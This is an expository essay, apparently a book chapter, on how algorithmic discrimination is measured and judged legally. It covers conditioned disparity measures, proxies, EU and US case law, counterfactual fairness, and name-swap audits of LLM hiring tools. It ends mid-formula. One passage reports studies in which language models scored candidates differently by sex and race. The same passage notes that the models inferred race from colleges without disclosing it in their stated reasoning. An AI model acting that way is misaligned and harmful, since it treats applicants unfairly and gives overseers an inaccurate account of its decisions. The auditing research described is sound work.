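Some factors carry both kinds of information. A postcode may help a lender predict local house prices, but where neighbourhoods are segregated it also predicts race well. American lenders once refused mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Jung and colleagues note that an analysis of these refusals that controlled for neighbourhood would have found no racial discrimination.

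*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) describes how conditional demographic parity is the same as ordinary demographic parity if nothing is held constant, and requires only that a model ignore the protected characteristic if every variable is held constant. Such a model gives identical prices to people with identical details, so an analyst who can add controls freely can make its disparity disappear. The paper proposes to permit only variables that capture real differences in expected loss and do not act as proxies. This rule is sensible but limited, because the postcode captures real differences in expected loss and also acts as a proxy.

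### Controlling for risk alone

Jung and colleagues offer a way to avoid arguing over each factor separately. Their method has three steps:

1. Use all the available information, including race, to estimate how likely each person is to have the outcome that the decision is meant to depend on.
2. Compare the groups' decision rates among people with the same estimated risk, and control for nothing else.
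3. Test how much the answer would change if the decision-makers had known something relevant that is missing from the data.

Under this method a diploma counts only as far as it predicts performance, and a postcode only as far as it predicts default.

One study analyzed 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk a person they have stopped if they believe that the person is carrying a weapon. They frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people. Controlling for everything that officers had recorded before the frisk reduced this ratio to about 1.2. The disparity was substantially larger among people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon, so controlling for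 everything had hidden much of it.

A simulation supports this reading. Jung and colleagues generated artificial stops in which race had no direct effect on the chance of a frisk, but the officers' reasons for frisking people matched the actual risk poorly. At equal risk, the disparity was 1.6 for Black and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians. The analysis with every control showed almost no disparity, while the new method's estimates were very close to the true figures.

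New York's frisks suit the method unusually well because they have one clear purpose and the police record whether they find a weapon. If an organisation has several aims, the analyst must decide how to weigh them. Jung and colleagues mention that finding a weapon near a school might matter more than finding one elsewhere, and that controlling for location could reintroduce included-variable bias. An employer who relies on biased performance ratings has a more basic problem, because the estimated "risk" will reflect the supervisors' prejudice and controlling for that risk will make the employer's decisions look fair.

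An older test needs no controls because it compares how decisions turn out. The economist Gary Becker argued that if a bank's minority borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank must have held them to a higher standard. Jung and colleagues show how the test can mislead. Suppose white applicants have either a 95 or a 50 percent chance of repaying, Black applicants have either a 99 or a 50 percent chance, and the bank lends to everyone above 90 percent. Black borrowers will repay more often, even though the bank applied the same standard to everyone. The same objection applies to the hit rates of police stops, where a wide gap between groups is suspicious but does not prove that officers used a lower threshold for Black people.

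### When the condition changes the verdict

The choice of condition can determine whether a correction appears to work. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues trained models on three well-known datasets, pushing the models towards demographic parity. They had no experts to choose the conditions for CDD, so they chose them arbitrarily: previous convictions for the COMPAS data, education for an income dataset, and grades for a dataset on American law-school admissions. They scored both demographic parity and CDD from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning equality.

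For race in the law-school data, demographic parity improved from 0.51 to 0.79 and the conditional score from 0.61 to 0.71. In the COMPAS data, demographic parity between Black and white defendants rose from 0.72 to 0.82, but the conditional score fell from 0.71 to 0.57. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues suggest that such a correction may go too far and disadvantage the previously better-off group. They are right if previous convictions are a fair basis for treating people differently. But if convictions partly reflect heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods, the conditional score may have fallen only because the corrected model relies less on a distorted record.

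Kamiran and co-authors suggested looking for a condition that correlates with both the protected characteristic and the outcome, and Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues took this into account. This check can find factors likely to change the result, but it cannot show which of them should, because a proxy for race would also correlate with both.

They also wrongly infer that the difference between the two scores is the part of the disparity that the condition explains. The first score compares the groups' selection rates, and the second compares one group's share of the accepted with its share of the rejected, so the scores can differ even when nothing is held constant. If a firm accepts 99 of 100 men and 90 of 100 women, the first score is 0.91 and the second is 0.52.

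### Small groups and chance findings

Each added condition also divides the data into smaller groups. de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2024) raise this objection in *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps*, their study of Breeze, a Dutch dating app whose operators suspected that its algorithm showed non-white users less often. People with the same income, or of the same height, may be comparable, but few people share both. They conclude that the measure works best when what people can fairly claim depends on exactly one measurable attribute.

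De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of how active someone is on a dating app. If members of one minority typically find a partner after a single date and leave, the app will show them less often without harming them, and it makes sense to compare equally active users. But they add that people the algorithm serves badly may look for romance elsewhere. Low activity could then be a result of the disparity, and holding it constant would hide part of the harm. They see promise in causal models, which can separate acceptable from unacceptable influences, but only if somebody has worked out what causes what.

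Small groups also distort the weighted average. If a subgroup contains nobody from the protected group, both shares are zero, and the formula counts this as perfect parity. Suppose all of a lender's Black applicants live in one of ten equally large towns, and the disparity there is 0.30. The other nine towns each contribute zero, so a company that conditions on town could correctly calculate and report an average disparity of only 0.03.

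If the analyst looks at each subgroup separately instead, some will show a disparity by chance. Quantargo's *Berkeley admissions data, 1973* quotes a count in which six of 85 departments showed a statistically significant disparity against men and four against women. At the usual 5 percent level, chance would produce about four such results, so several of the ten may be flukes. Wachter and colleagues recommend testing a subgroup on its own only if there was good reason to suspect a problem before anyone saw the figures, and using the average otherwise.

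### Choosing conditions before a case reaches court

Wachter and colleagues leave the courts to choose the conditions case by case. Others agree that statistics cannot determine the choice. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), which concerns the demographic make-up of AI-generated content, observes that the mathematical definition does not justify an analyst's choice of variables. Grazioso and colleagues say that whether a control is legitimate is a normative question, and compare it to the defence of objective justification.

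This settles who should make the final decision. But a developer has to test a system before releasing it, and most systems will never come before a judge. Reporting only the raw disparity is also a choice, because it amounts to deciding that no difference between the groups is relevant.

A developer can start by writing down which rule or decision the test is about. A recruitment site testing whether its software ranks men and women fairly for each vacancy can hold the vacancy constant. If the site also decides who sees which vacancies, it needs a second test that does not hold the vacancy constant, because its own system helped determine who applied for what.

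There may be evidence on whether each remaining factor predicts what the organisation cares about, and whether it does so equally well in each group. Duke Power, for example, could have compared the work of employees with and without diplomas. The developer should also fix the list of conditions before seeing any results, because trying 20 conditions and reporting the most favourable one reveals little about the system.

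It then helps to publish the raw disparity next to the result for each condition, with the number of people in every subgroup. If the gap is about the same under every defensible condition, it hardly matters which one a court would choose. If it disappears only when the analyst holds one disputed factor constant, the two sides can focus on that factor. At Berkeley, they would debate why so few women applied to departments A and B, and whether the university contributed to this.

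## Whether a protected characteristic caused the decision

The remaining dispute over Berkeley is about causes. Developers often try to avoid such disputes by deleting the protected characteristic from the data, but the rest of the data usually contains enough information to reconstruct it. Sex, for example, can still influence the decisions of a program that has no record of anyone's sex.

### Deleting the characteristic

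Suppose half of a firm's applicants are women, and a CV may include any of five details, such as a particular hobby or charity work. Each detail appears on 70 percent of the women's CVs and 30 percent of the men's, and within each sex the details are unrelated to one another. Any single detail is a weak proxy for sex, because someone who used it to guess an applicant's sex would be wrong 30 percent of the time.

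The details are much more informative together than separately. Each one present multiplies the odds that the applicant is a woman by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. For an applicant with all five, the odds are 2.33⁵, or about 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6 percent. The table shows how often a guess based on the majority of the details would be right across all applicants.

| Number of details | Correct guesses |
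|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 21 | 97% |

Real details overlap, so the accuracy would rise more slowly, but a real CV also contains far more than 21 of them.

Suppose past recruiters took ten points off every woman's score, and a program learns to predict those scores without being told the applicant's sex. If the details are otherwise irrelevant, the most accurate program subtracts ten points times the probability that the applicant is a woman. With five details, women lose 7.6 points on average and men lose 2.4. Leaving out sex removes only about half of the gap. It also moves part of the penalty onto men with unusual CVs, such as a man with all five details, who loses 9.9 points.

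A program may have the information to identify a group without using it. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes proxy capacity, which is how well some features reveal a protected characteristic, from proxy use, which is whether those features influence the result. For example, a photograph usually reveals skin colour, but not every program that processes photographs uses that information.

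An auditor can measure the capacity of the other features to act as proxies for a protected characteristic by training a second model to predict the characteristic from them. Simpler measures can miss a strong proxy. Weerts and colleagues examined a dataset from the 1994 United States census with a column for each person's relationship to the householder. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable), this column scored only 0.271 as a proxy for sex. Yet 19,715 of the 19,716 people listed as husbands were male, and 2,328 of the 2,331 listed as wives were female. The score was low because other entries, such as "not in family", reveal little about a person's sex.

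In 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed but did not adopt a provision that would have protected housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if they used no protected characteristics or close proxies. Xiang and Raji object that the presence or absence of such variables does not show whether the characteristic and the result are causally connected.

### Pregnancy and country of birth

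In EU law, a decision based on a proxy can be direct discrimination if the proxy is inseparable from the protected characteristic. The leading case is *Dekker* (1990). Ms Dekker applied to teach at a Dutch training centre for young adults and told the selection committee she was three months pregnant. The committee still recommended her as the best candidate. The board turned her down because it would have had to pay her benefits during her leave without being reimbursed, according to the summary in inimoigustegiid.ee's *Case C-177/88 Dekker*.

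The EU Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination, since only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy. The cost to the centre did not excuse the refusal. The headnote to *Dekker v Stichting Vormingscentrum Voor Jong Volwassenen* records that it also made no difference that no man had applied. Most women are not pregnant at any given time, so pregnancy is a poor way to identify women, but it was enough that the criterion could harm only women.

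In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that country of birth did not pass this test. A lender had asked a car loan customer, Ismar Huskic, for extra identification. He was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina but had been a Danish citizen since 2000. The lender did not ask his partner, who was born in Denmark, for the same proof. A Danish equality board had found indirect discrimination, and a district court had thought it was direct.

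The EU Court of Justice found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. It reasoned that ethnic origin depends on several factors, including nationality, religion, language and cultural background. Country of birth is at most one of them and cannot establish a person's ethnic origin by itself. The Court did not ask how many of the lender's foreign-born customers belonged to ethnic minorities, so a strong correlation between foreign birth and minority ethnicity in the lender's files would not have helped Huskic.

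The Court left more room for such claims in a later Danish case. A housing law required towns to reduce public family housing in certain deprived areas where more than half of the residents were "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". Tenants who faced losing their homes sued. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025) explains that a single factor such as country of birth is still not sufficient. But a criterion that covers several ethnic origins can be inseparable from ethnic origin, and a law's preparatory documents can help show this. The Court added that an indirect disadvantage need not fall on only one ethnic group, which partly answers the criticism that *Jyske Finans* would leave mixed minorities unprotected.

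The Danish court must decide whether the law was based on ethnic origin. Under the ruling, reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025), the discrimination would be direct if the legislature acted on the ethnic origin of most residents and so treated everyone in those areas less favourably. A machine-learning model that gives the same postcodes a low score has no preparatory papers. Its developer may have notes on why they included the postcode, but often the only reason is that it improved the predictions.

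British judges have used a stricter test than the EU Court of Justice. Weerts and colleagues illustrate the British test with *James v Eastleigh* (1990), in which a council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so among people aged 60 to 64 only men had to pay, and the rule corresponded exactly to sex. The EU Court seems to require less. It has said that an employer who bans only large, conspicuous signs of political, philosophical or religious belief may discriminate directly on grounds of religion, because some religions require such signs. That ban would also apply to a person wearing a large political badge, so it does not correspond exactly to religion.

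### A CV tool and a women's college

Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, challenged the assumption of most writers on algorithms that proxies raise only questions of indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination in EU law does not require intent, so it should not matter that a computer selected the criterion. If the criterion is inseparable from a protected characteristic and counts against someone, that person has been treated less favourably on grounds of the characteristic. The distinction matters in practice because an employer can usually justify direct discrimination only by showing that the job genuinely requires the characteristic (Kelly-Lyth, 2023, *Algorithmic discrimination at work*).

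The argument is easiest to apply to a tool that marks down graduates of a women's college, as Amazon's abandoned program did. If the college admits only women, everyone who loses points for attending it is a woman. Most women went elsewhere and lose nothing, but that need not defeat the claim, just as it did not in *Dekker* that many women were not pregnant. A claimant would also have to show that the tool used the information about the college and that this information significantly influenced the result. An auditor could replace the college on an application with a mixed one of similar size and reputation and see whether the score rises. If it does, the claimant has a good case for direct discrimination, and the employer could not answer it by showing that the tool predicts performance well.

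The comparison with a similar mixed college is important because a tool that gives low scores to all small colleges would also give one to this college, but the reason would be its size. Weerts and colleagues describe a British case in which a manager dismissed a woman after their relationship ended. She would not have been in that relationship but for her sex, yet the tribunal treated the break-up as the reason for her dismissal and her sex as part of the background.

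It is harder to tell whether a protected characteristic caused a decision when the proxy consists of several features. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Having attended the school reveals a person's sex only if the person is also above a certain age. A program could learn such a combination without its developer noticing. Advertising software that locates phones to the nearest metre could distinguish people in the men's and women's toilets of the same building.

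Weerts and colleagues infer from the cases that an inseparable proxy must have a deterministic link to the characteristic, so that the criterion would not have applied to the person but for her sex. The five details in the earlier example would fail this test because a few men have all five. The legal category therefore does not depend on the size of the effect. A program could take 9.9 points off nearly every applicant with that profile and still fall under the more lenient rules on indirect discrimination, while a tool that took one point off for a women's college would discriminate directly if someone lost the job because of it.

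The "but for" test also gives an awkward result in *Kalliri*. A woman of 1.68 m would very probably have been taller than 1.70 m if she had been a man, yet the Court treated the height rule as indirect discrimination. Her case differs from Ms Dekker's because the rule also excluded short men. This suggests the courts care more about who else the criterion harms than about what would have happened to the claimant.

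*Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Campbell and Smith, 2022) draws the line differently, counting discrimination as direct when the decision-maker regards a person's protected characteristic as a reason for treating them badly. A program does not regard anything as a reason, so on this view whether the women's college case is direct discrimination probably depends on what the employer thought. No formula can predict which approach a court will take. In their earlier paper on EU law, Weerts and colleagues warn that the EU Court of Justice has been inconsistent and might treat a tool like Amazon's as a case of indirect discrimination.

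### Counterfactual fairness

Computer scientists have tried to make "but for her sex" precise with causal models. As Carey and Wu describe it, a structural causal model has variables that it explains, background variables that it takes as given, and an equation for each explained variable. Researchers usually draw the model as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. If women lose years of work to childcare and an employer's program scores people by experience, the graph is

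sex → years of experience → score

Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva used such models to define counterfactual fairness in 2017. Let A be the protected characteristic, X the person's other recorded features, U the background variables and Ŷ the prediction. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every possible result y and every alternative value a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

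The subscript A←a′ means that the analyst sets A to a′ in the model and recalculates everything that depends on A. The left side of the equation is the probability of each result for a person with features x and characteristic a, and the right side is the probability if that same person had belonged to the other group.

Suppose women in some occupation have two years less experience than they would have had as men, and the program awards one point per year. The calculation for a woman with five years of experience has three steps:

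1. Use her record to infer her background. She would have had seven years without the loss, so U is 7.
2. Change her sex in the model.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. Her experience becomes seven years and her score rises from 5 to 7.

The program is therefore not counterfactually fair. A test that changed only the entry for sex in her file would not have revealed this, because the program never uses that entry.

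Kusner and colleagues showed that a program is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected characteristic does not affect, directly or through other variables. This rule is demanding because sex or ethnic origin may affect almost everything on a CV, including qualifications the job clearly requires. A hospital that hired only qualified surgeons would violate counterfactual fairness if sex had affected who went to medical school.

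### Acceptable and unacceptable paths

Path-specific measures relax the rule by letting the analyst accept some of the ways a characteristic affects a decision. Kilbertus and co-authors (2017) proposed that an analyst label certain variables as "resolving", meaning that their influence on the decision is acceptable even though the protected characteristic affects them. Any path from the characteristic to the decision that avoids these variables then counts as discrimination. In a second version, the analyst labels some variables as proxies and tests whether changing them would change the prediction. Nabi and Shpitser (2018) measure the effect along the unacceptable paths and train a model that keeps it within a chosen limit.

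A small example shows how much depends on the labels. A program scores applicants for an engineering job by giving ten points for a technical degree and two points for each year of experience. Among the applicants, 60 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women have the degree, and the men average eight years of experience against the women's six. Assume that within each sex the degree and experience are unrelated, and that the graph has two paths:

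- sex → technical degree → score
- sex → years of experience → score

The first path adds 3 points (10 × 0.3) to the gap between men's and women's average scores, and the second adds 4 points (2 × 2).

| Paths labelled acceptable | Gap that counts as discrimination |
|---|---|
| Neither | 7 points |
| Degree only | 4 points |
| Experience only | 3 points |
| Both | 0 points |

The applicants, the program and the graph are the same in every row. An employer could reasonably say that an engineer needs the degree. A claimant could reply that many of the missing years were maternity leave, which after *Dekker* is hard to separate from sex. This is the same kind of disagreement as whether to hold experience constant, but the graph makes it easier to see what each side is asking for.

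The shape of the graph does not separate direct from indirect discrimination either. In *Kalliri*, sex affected height and height affected the decision. With the CV tool, sex affects who attends the women's college, and attendance affects the score. Both graphs link sex to the decision only through one other variable, yet the first case was indirect discrimination and the second may well be direct. The cases differ because men can be short but cannot attend the college, and the arrows do not show this.

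### Several graphs for the same data

These methods assume that the analyst has the right graph. Data alone usually cannot supply it. Suppose, in the engineering example, that technical graduates of either sex turn out to have four more years of experience than other applicants, while all the averages stay the same. At least two explanations fit the records:

- People with technical degrees find steadier work, so the degree affects experience.
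- People who have worked for longer are more likely to go back and take a technical degree, so experience affects the degree.

The employer and the claimant now agree that the influence of the degree is acceptable. On the first explanation, 1.2 years of the two-year gap in experience result from the degree gap (0.3 × 4), so only the other 0.8 years count against the program, which leaves 1.6 points of discrimination. On the second explanation, the whole two-year gap arose before the degree, so all of it counts, which leaves 4 points.

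People sometimes dispute whether the protected characteristic is a cause at all. An ethnic group may be concentrated in one postcode because its members faced housing discrimination. Or it may be concentrated there because their grandparents settled near a port, in which case family history explains both ethnicity and address. A score based on postcode could violate counterfactual fairness under the first explanation and satisfy it under the second.

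This objection is serious, but evidence can help answer it. Dates on the CVs would show whether most applicants took their degrees before or after they worked, and historical research can establish how a neighbourhood came to be segregated. An analyst can also report the result under every plausible causal graph. But someone has to collect the evidence, and causes that nobody recorded may remain in doubt.

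### Whether race and sex can change on their own

A deeper objection applies even to an analyst who knows everything about the data. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann set it out in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2018), named after a comedy sketch in which Murphy disguises himself as a white man. The argument runs roughly as follows:

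1. To say that race caused a decision, in the counterfactual sense, is to say that the decision would have been different if the person's race had been different and everything else had stayed the same.
2. This makes sense only if race is one thing and "everything else" is another, so that the first can change without the second.
3. Race is a social category. Where people of a certain race live, how others see them and what has happened to them are part of what it means to belong to that race in a given society, rather than effects of some separate trait.
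4. An analyst who holds all of that fixed has therefore removed most of what race is, and one who lets it vary is no longer changing only race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extended the argument to machine learning in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). Using a causal graph means assuming that one arrow can be changed without changing the others. They argue that this assumption fails for sex, because many of its supposed effects give the category its social meaning. If nobody associated women with childcare, being a woman would mean something different. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) add that a statement about what would have happened to someone had they been of another race has no clear truth value until the analyst explains what race is and which imagined world to compare with ours.

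The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is plausible for much of what people mean by race but less plausible for every item in a dataset. Being refused a flat because of one's race, for instance, seems to be an effect of that person's race, even if the frequency of such refusals is part of what race means in that society. Defenders of causal methods can accept that race is a social category and still maintain that social facts have causes and effects. Weerts and colleagues cite several who argue that causal analysis is useful because it requires an auditor to specify exactly which cause is at issue, which may be a large-scale social structure.

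Another reply is to study what a decision-maker perceives. Greiner and Rubin argued in 2011 that an experimenter can randomly assign the race an employer perceives, for example by changing the name on an application, even though nobody can randomly assign a person's race. Everything that happened to the applicant before the employer saw the name can then stay fixed. Sen and Wasow (2016) treat race as a bundle of elements, and an experimenter can change some of these separately, such as a name or a dialect.

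This kind of experiment avoids the fourth premise because it tests only how an employer reacts to a signal of race, not what would have happened to an applicant who had lived a whole life as a member of another race. Kohler-Hausmann's point still applies in part, since the experimenter needs to know what a name means in a particular society to say that it signals race.

Philosophers and courts still find counterfactuals useful. Loi, Nappo and Viganò (2023), in *How I Would have been Differently Treated*, argue that a counterfactual condition is necessary for discrimination, and that Lippert-Rasmussen's definition counts too much as discrimination because it lacks one. Courts often ask how a hypothetical comparator would have fared. *Counterfactual fairness*, a study of a court case about how a food delivery platform ranked its riders, finds that the court's definition of direct discrimination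 closely resembled the computer scientists' definition. The platform had corrected riders' scores for some absences, such as those after an accident at work, by simulating what would have happened without the absence. The court concluded that the platform had deliberately chosen not to correct scores for absences with other causes.

### Changing names on CVs

Researchers can run Greiner and Rubin's experiment on a language model by giving it the same CV under different names and comparing its answers. They can repeat this thousands of times in an afternoon. Three studies from 2025 did this and reached different conclusions about who benefits.

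An, Huang and colleagues, in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), had five models score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned names. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Women received higher scores than similar men, while Black men received lower scores than similar white men. If an employer used a cut-off score to decide whom to hire, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

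David Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for jobs in 70 professions. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so a difference in quality between the CVs could not explain the result. Across 30,800 choices, the models picked the woman 56.9 percent of the time. When Rozado had them rate one CV at a time, the women's advantage was negligible. These results are compatible because when a model must choose between two candidates it rates equally, a preference too small to affect the ratings can still determine the choice.

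Karvonen and Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and several open ones for bias in hiring decisions. Simple instructions not to discriminate worked in a test with little context but failed once the researchers added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. The models also inferred race from candidates' colleges without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

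Black men did worse in the first study and Black candidates did better in the third, even though both studies included GPT-4o. An earlier study by Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used a different kind of model, which ranks CVs by how closely their text matches a job description, and found a preference for white-associated names in 85.1 percent of its tests and for women's names in only 11.1 percent. The models, names, CVs and instructions all differed between the studies. Names can also suggest age or social class, so two lists of "Black names" may not send the same signal. An employer therefore cannot safely rely on a result from any of these studies and would have to test its own model with its own instructions, repeating the test whenever either changes.

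A well-run test of this kind is good evidence of direct discrimination. If only the name changed and the score fell, the name lowered the score. A woman's first name is about as closely tied to her sex as attendance at a women's college, although a few names are used by both sexes. Discrimination based on ethnic origin is harder to show after *Jyske Finans*, because an employer could argue that a name, like a birthplace, is only one factor in ethnic origin. An individual claimant also needs evidence about their own application, not just an average. Because a language model may give different answers to the same CV, the claimant would want the employer to run that application many times under each name.

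A test that finds no effect from changing applicants' names proves much less than one that finds an effect. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and a program rejects only those who have had a career break of more than a year. Ten of the men and 40 of the women have had one, so the program accepts 90 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women. Changing the names would not alter any of these decisions. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) criticise empirical research on discrimination because most of it estimates the effect of race on decisions, which can miss unjustified disparities in decisions that take no account of race.

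An auditor can change more than the applicant's name. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, separates protected characteristics and their proxies from "merit" features. The method resets the protected characteristics and proxies to the favoured group's values, scores each person again and flags every decision that changes. In a test on census data, with high income standing in for a successful application, reviewing only the 5 percent of decisions that the method ranked highest would have found 55 percent of the people harmed, compared with 6 percent if people had been chosen by their group.

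That figure is less impressive than it looks, because Barach defines a harmed person as someone whose result changes when the same features are reset. The method cannot detect a proxy that the auditor has classed as merit. Correcting the flagged decisions reduced the disparity but did not bring the ratio of selection rates up to four-fifths, because the merit features still carried information about the protected groups. For the COMPAS data, Barach counts prior offences as merit, which critics of the arrest records dispute. If an auditor classed career breaks as merit in the earlier example, the method would flag nothing, and the 40 rejected women would have to ask the employer why a year away from work matters for the job.

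## Whether an unequal effect is justified

An employer that rejects applicants with long career breaks may be acting lawfully if it has a good enough reason for the rule, even though it rejects far more women than men. The size of the disparity does not show what the rule is for or whether a milder rule would achieve the same purpose.

### The EU test

The EU Court of Justice set out its test for objective justification in *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz*, a 1986 case about a German department store that kept many part-timers out of its pension scheme. The store argued that it wanted to make full-time work more attractive because part-timers tended to refuse to work late afternoons and Saturdays. The Court held that the exclusion's effect on women would not be enough to establish a breach if the exclusion met a real need of the business and was appropriate and necessary for achieving the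 store's aim. It left the German judges to decide whether the exclusion met this test.

The store's argument shows what each step involves:

1. Legitimate aim. Having enough staff on a Saturday is a real business need. The aim must also have nothing to do with discrimination, so a wish to employ fewer women would fail at once.
2. Suitability. The pension has to bring people in at the unpopular hours. If full-timers avoid Saturdays too, the exclusion does not serve its aim.
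3. Necessity. The store could have written Saturday shifts into its contracts or paid extra for them. If either would fill the shifts equally well, it did not need to exclude anyone from the pension.
4. Proportionality in the narrow sense. Even if nothing milder works, losing a pension may be too high a price for better staffing on a few afternoons. The directives do not list this step separately, and judges often treat it as part of necessity.

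Staff rotas would help with the second and third steps. The fourth step means weighing a woman's retirement income against a shop's convenience, which can't be done from a rota. Weerts and colleagues note that the law offers no concrete guidelines on when a measure is necessary.

### When the disparity follows an existing inequality

The strictness of the test may also depend on which group was already worse off. The EU Court of Justice's *YS v NK* (2020) concerned a retired employee of an Austrian company majority-owned by the province of Lower Austria. One law took a share of the part of his company pension above a set limit, rising from 5 to 25 percent. Another cancelled his 2018 pension increase because he received more than €4,980 a month. He alleged indirect sex discrimination because most people with such large pensions were men.

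*Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 7 May 2020* argues that any disparity between the sexes caused by the pension deductions would need less justification than usual. Men had more of the large pensions because they earned more on average and held more of the management posts. The deductions did not worsen economic inequality between the sexes, unlike the rules in earlier cases.

Kokott then applied the usual steps. Austria wanted to relieve the public budget and to narrow differences between pensions that it considered unfair. It had made similar cuts for civil servants, so it acted consistently. The deductions applied only to pensions more than 290 percent above the average, and they rose with the size of the pension. She concluded that the laws were not evidently inappropriate. Her opinion did not bind the Court. According to the summary in *ECJ 24 September 2020, Case C-223/19*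 (2020), the Court ruled that deductions of this kind do not necessarily amount to sex or age discrimination.

On Kokott's approach, a ratio alone cannot show whether an unequal effect is justified. Suppose one company withholds a bonus from top earners, who are mostly men, and another withholds training from part-timers, who are mostly women. Both policies could produce a ratio of 0.80 between the sexes, but the second company would need a better reason because its policy adds to an existing inequality. An auditor could find figures on pay, but somebody would still have to decide which existing inequalities count.

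### The American sequence

Under Title VII, the American employment statute, a disparate impact claim has three steps. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) lists them as follows:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
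3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

Lawyers have argued over the second step for decades. In *Griggs* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer's lack of discriminatory intent did not justify a high-school diploma requirement unrelated to the job. In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Court made claimants prove that the employer's justification was inadequate. Congress moved that burden back to employers in 1991 but still required claimants to identify the specific practice that causes the disparity.

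*Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) describes the same three steps in American housing and credit law. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. It has never ruled on them under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, although lower courts and regulators have allowed them.

The American and European tests are similar, but they place the hardest burden on different parties. A European employer has to show that its rule is necessary, which includes explaining why milder rules would not work, whereas an American claimant has to produce a better alternative. Producing one is hard when the rule is a written exam, and much harder when it is a program whose training data the employer will not hand over.

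Kokott's approach would also be harder to adopt under American law. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate impact law protects majority and minority groups equally. It relies on *Ames*, a unanimous 2025 Supreme Court decision that rejected an extra burden on majority-group claimants. *Ames* was about disparate treatment, but under the same reasoning, the man with the large pension and the woman without one would face the same test.

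### Accuracy as a defence

A company usually defends a program by showing that it predicts well. Developers set aside some past records and count how often the program predicts their outcomes correctly. A good result shows that the program has found a real pattern in those records. In *Griggs*, Duke Power had no such evidence for its diploma requirement.

A program can be highly accurate and still be useless for choosing among applicants. If 90 percent of new employees stay for at least a year, a program that predicts that everybody will stay is 90 percent accurate. The company should also compare the program with whatever it would use instead. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* cites research showing that COMPAS is right about 65 percent of the time, roughly as often as people with no expertise in criminal justice.

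Even a program that clearly beats the alternatives may not serve the company's aim. It may predict the wrong outcome, as it did when the hospitals that wanted to find the sickest patients used medical costs. Next year's applicants may differ from last year's. An accurate prediction may also lead to the wrong decision, which no accuracy test would reveal. Suppose a court wants defendants to turn up for trial, and a program predicts perfectly who will miss a hearing. The court could lock those people up, but if most of them simply forget the date, a text message would serve the same aim with almost no burden on anyone.

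Which models count as alternatives also depends on how the company describes its aim. If the aim is "to make the most accurate predictions possible", no less accurate model can achieve it, so none counts as an alternative. Dozens of models may qualify if the aim is instead "to hire enough people who can do the job". Courts should be wary of the first description, since hardly any business wants accuracy for its own sake.

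The American *Uniform Guidelines*, the source of the four-fifths rule, ask employers for more than an accuracy figure once a procedure has an adverse impact. The employer must validate the procedure in one of three ways:

- Criterion-related validity means that results on the procedure go with important parts of how people behave at work.
- Content validity means that the procedure is a fair sample of the job, like a typing test for a typist.
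- Construct validity means that the procedure measures a trait that matters for the job, such as patience in a nurse.

The first kind is fairly easy to establish for a machine learning model, because training consists largely of finding such correlations. Content validity is much harder to establish. A program that scores voices or hobbies may predict performance ratings without testing anything that resembles the work.

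### Why equally accurate models differ

Two models can be equally accurate and still pick different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes models that reach their predictions in different ways from models that make different predictions about the same people, and only the second kind of difference can change a disparity.

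Borderline cases explain much of it. Let q be the chance that an applicant will succeed, given everything in the file. Selecting that applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − q, and rejecting them is a mistake with probability q. Changing the decision from selection to rejection therefore adds

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

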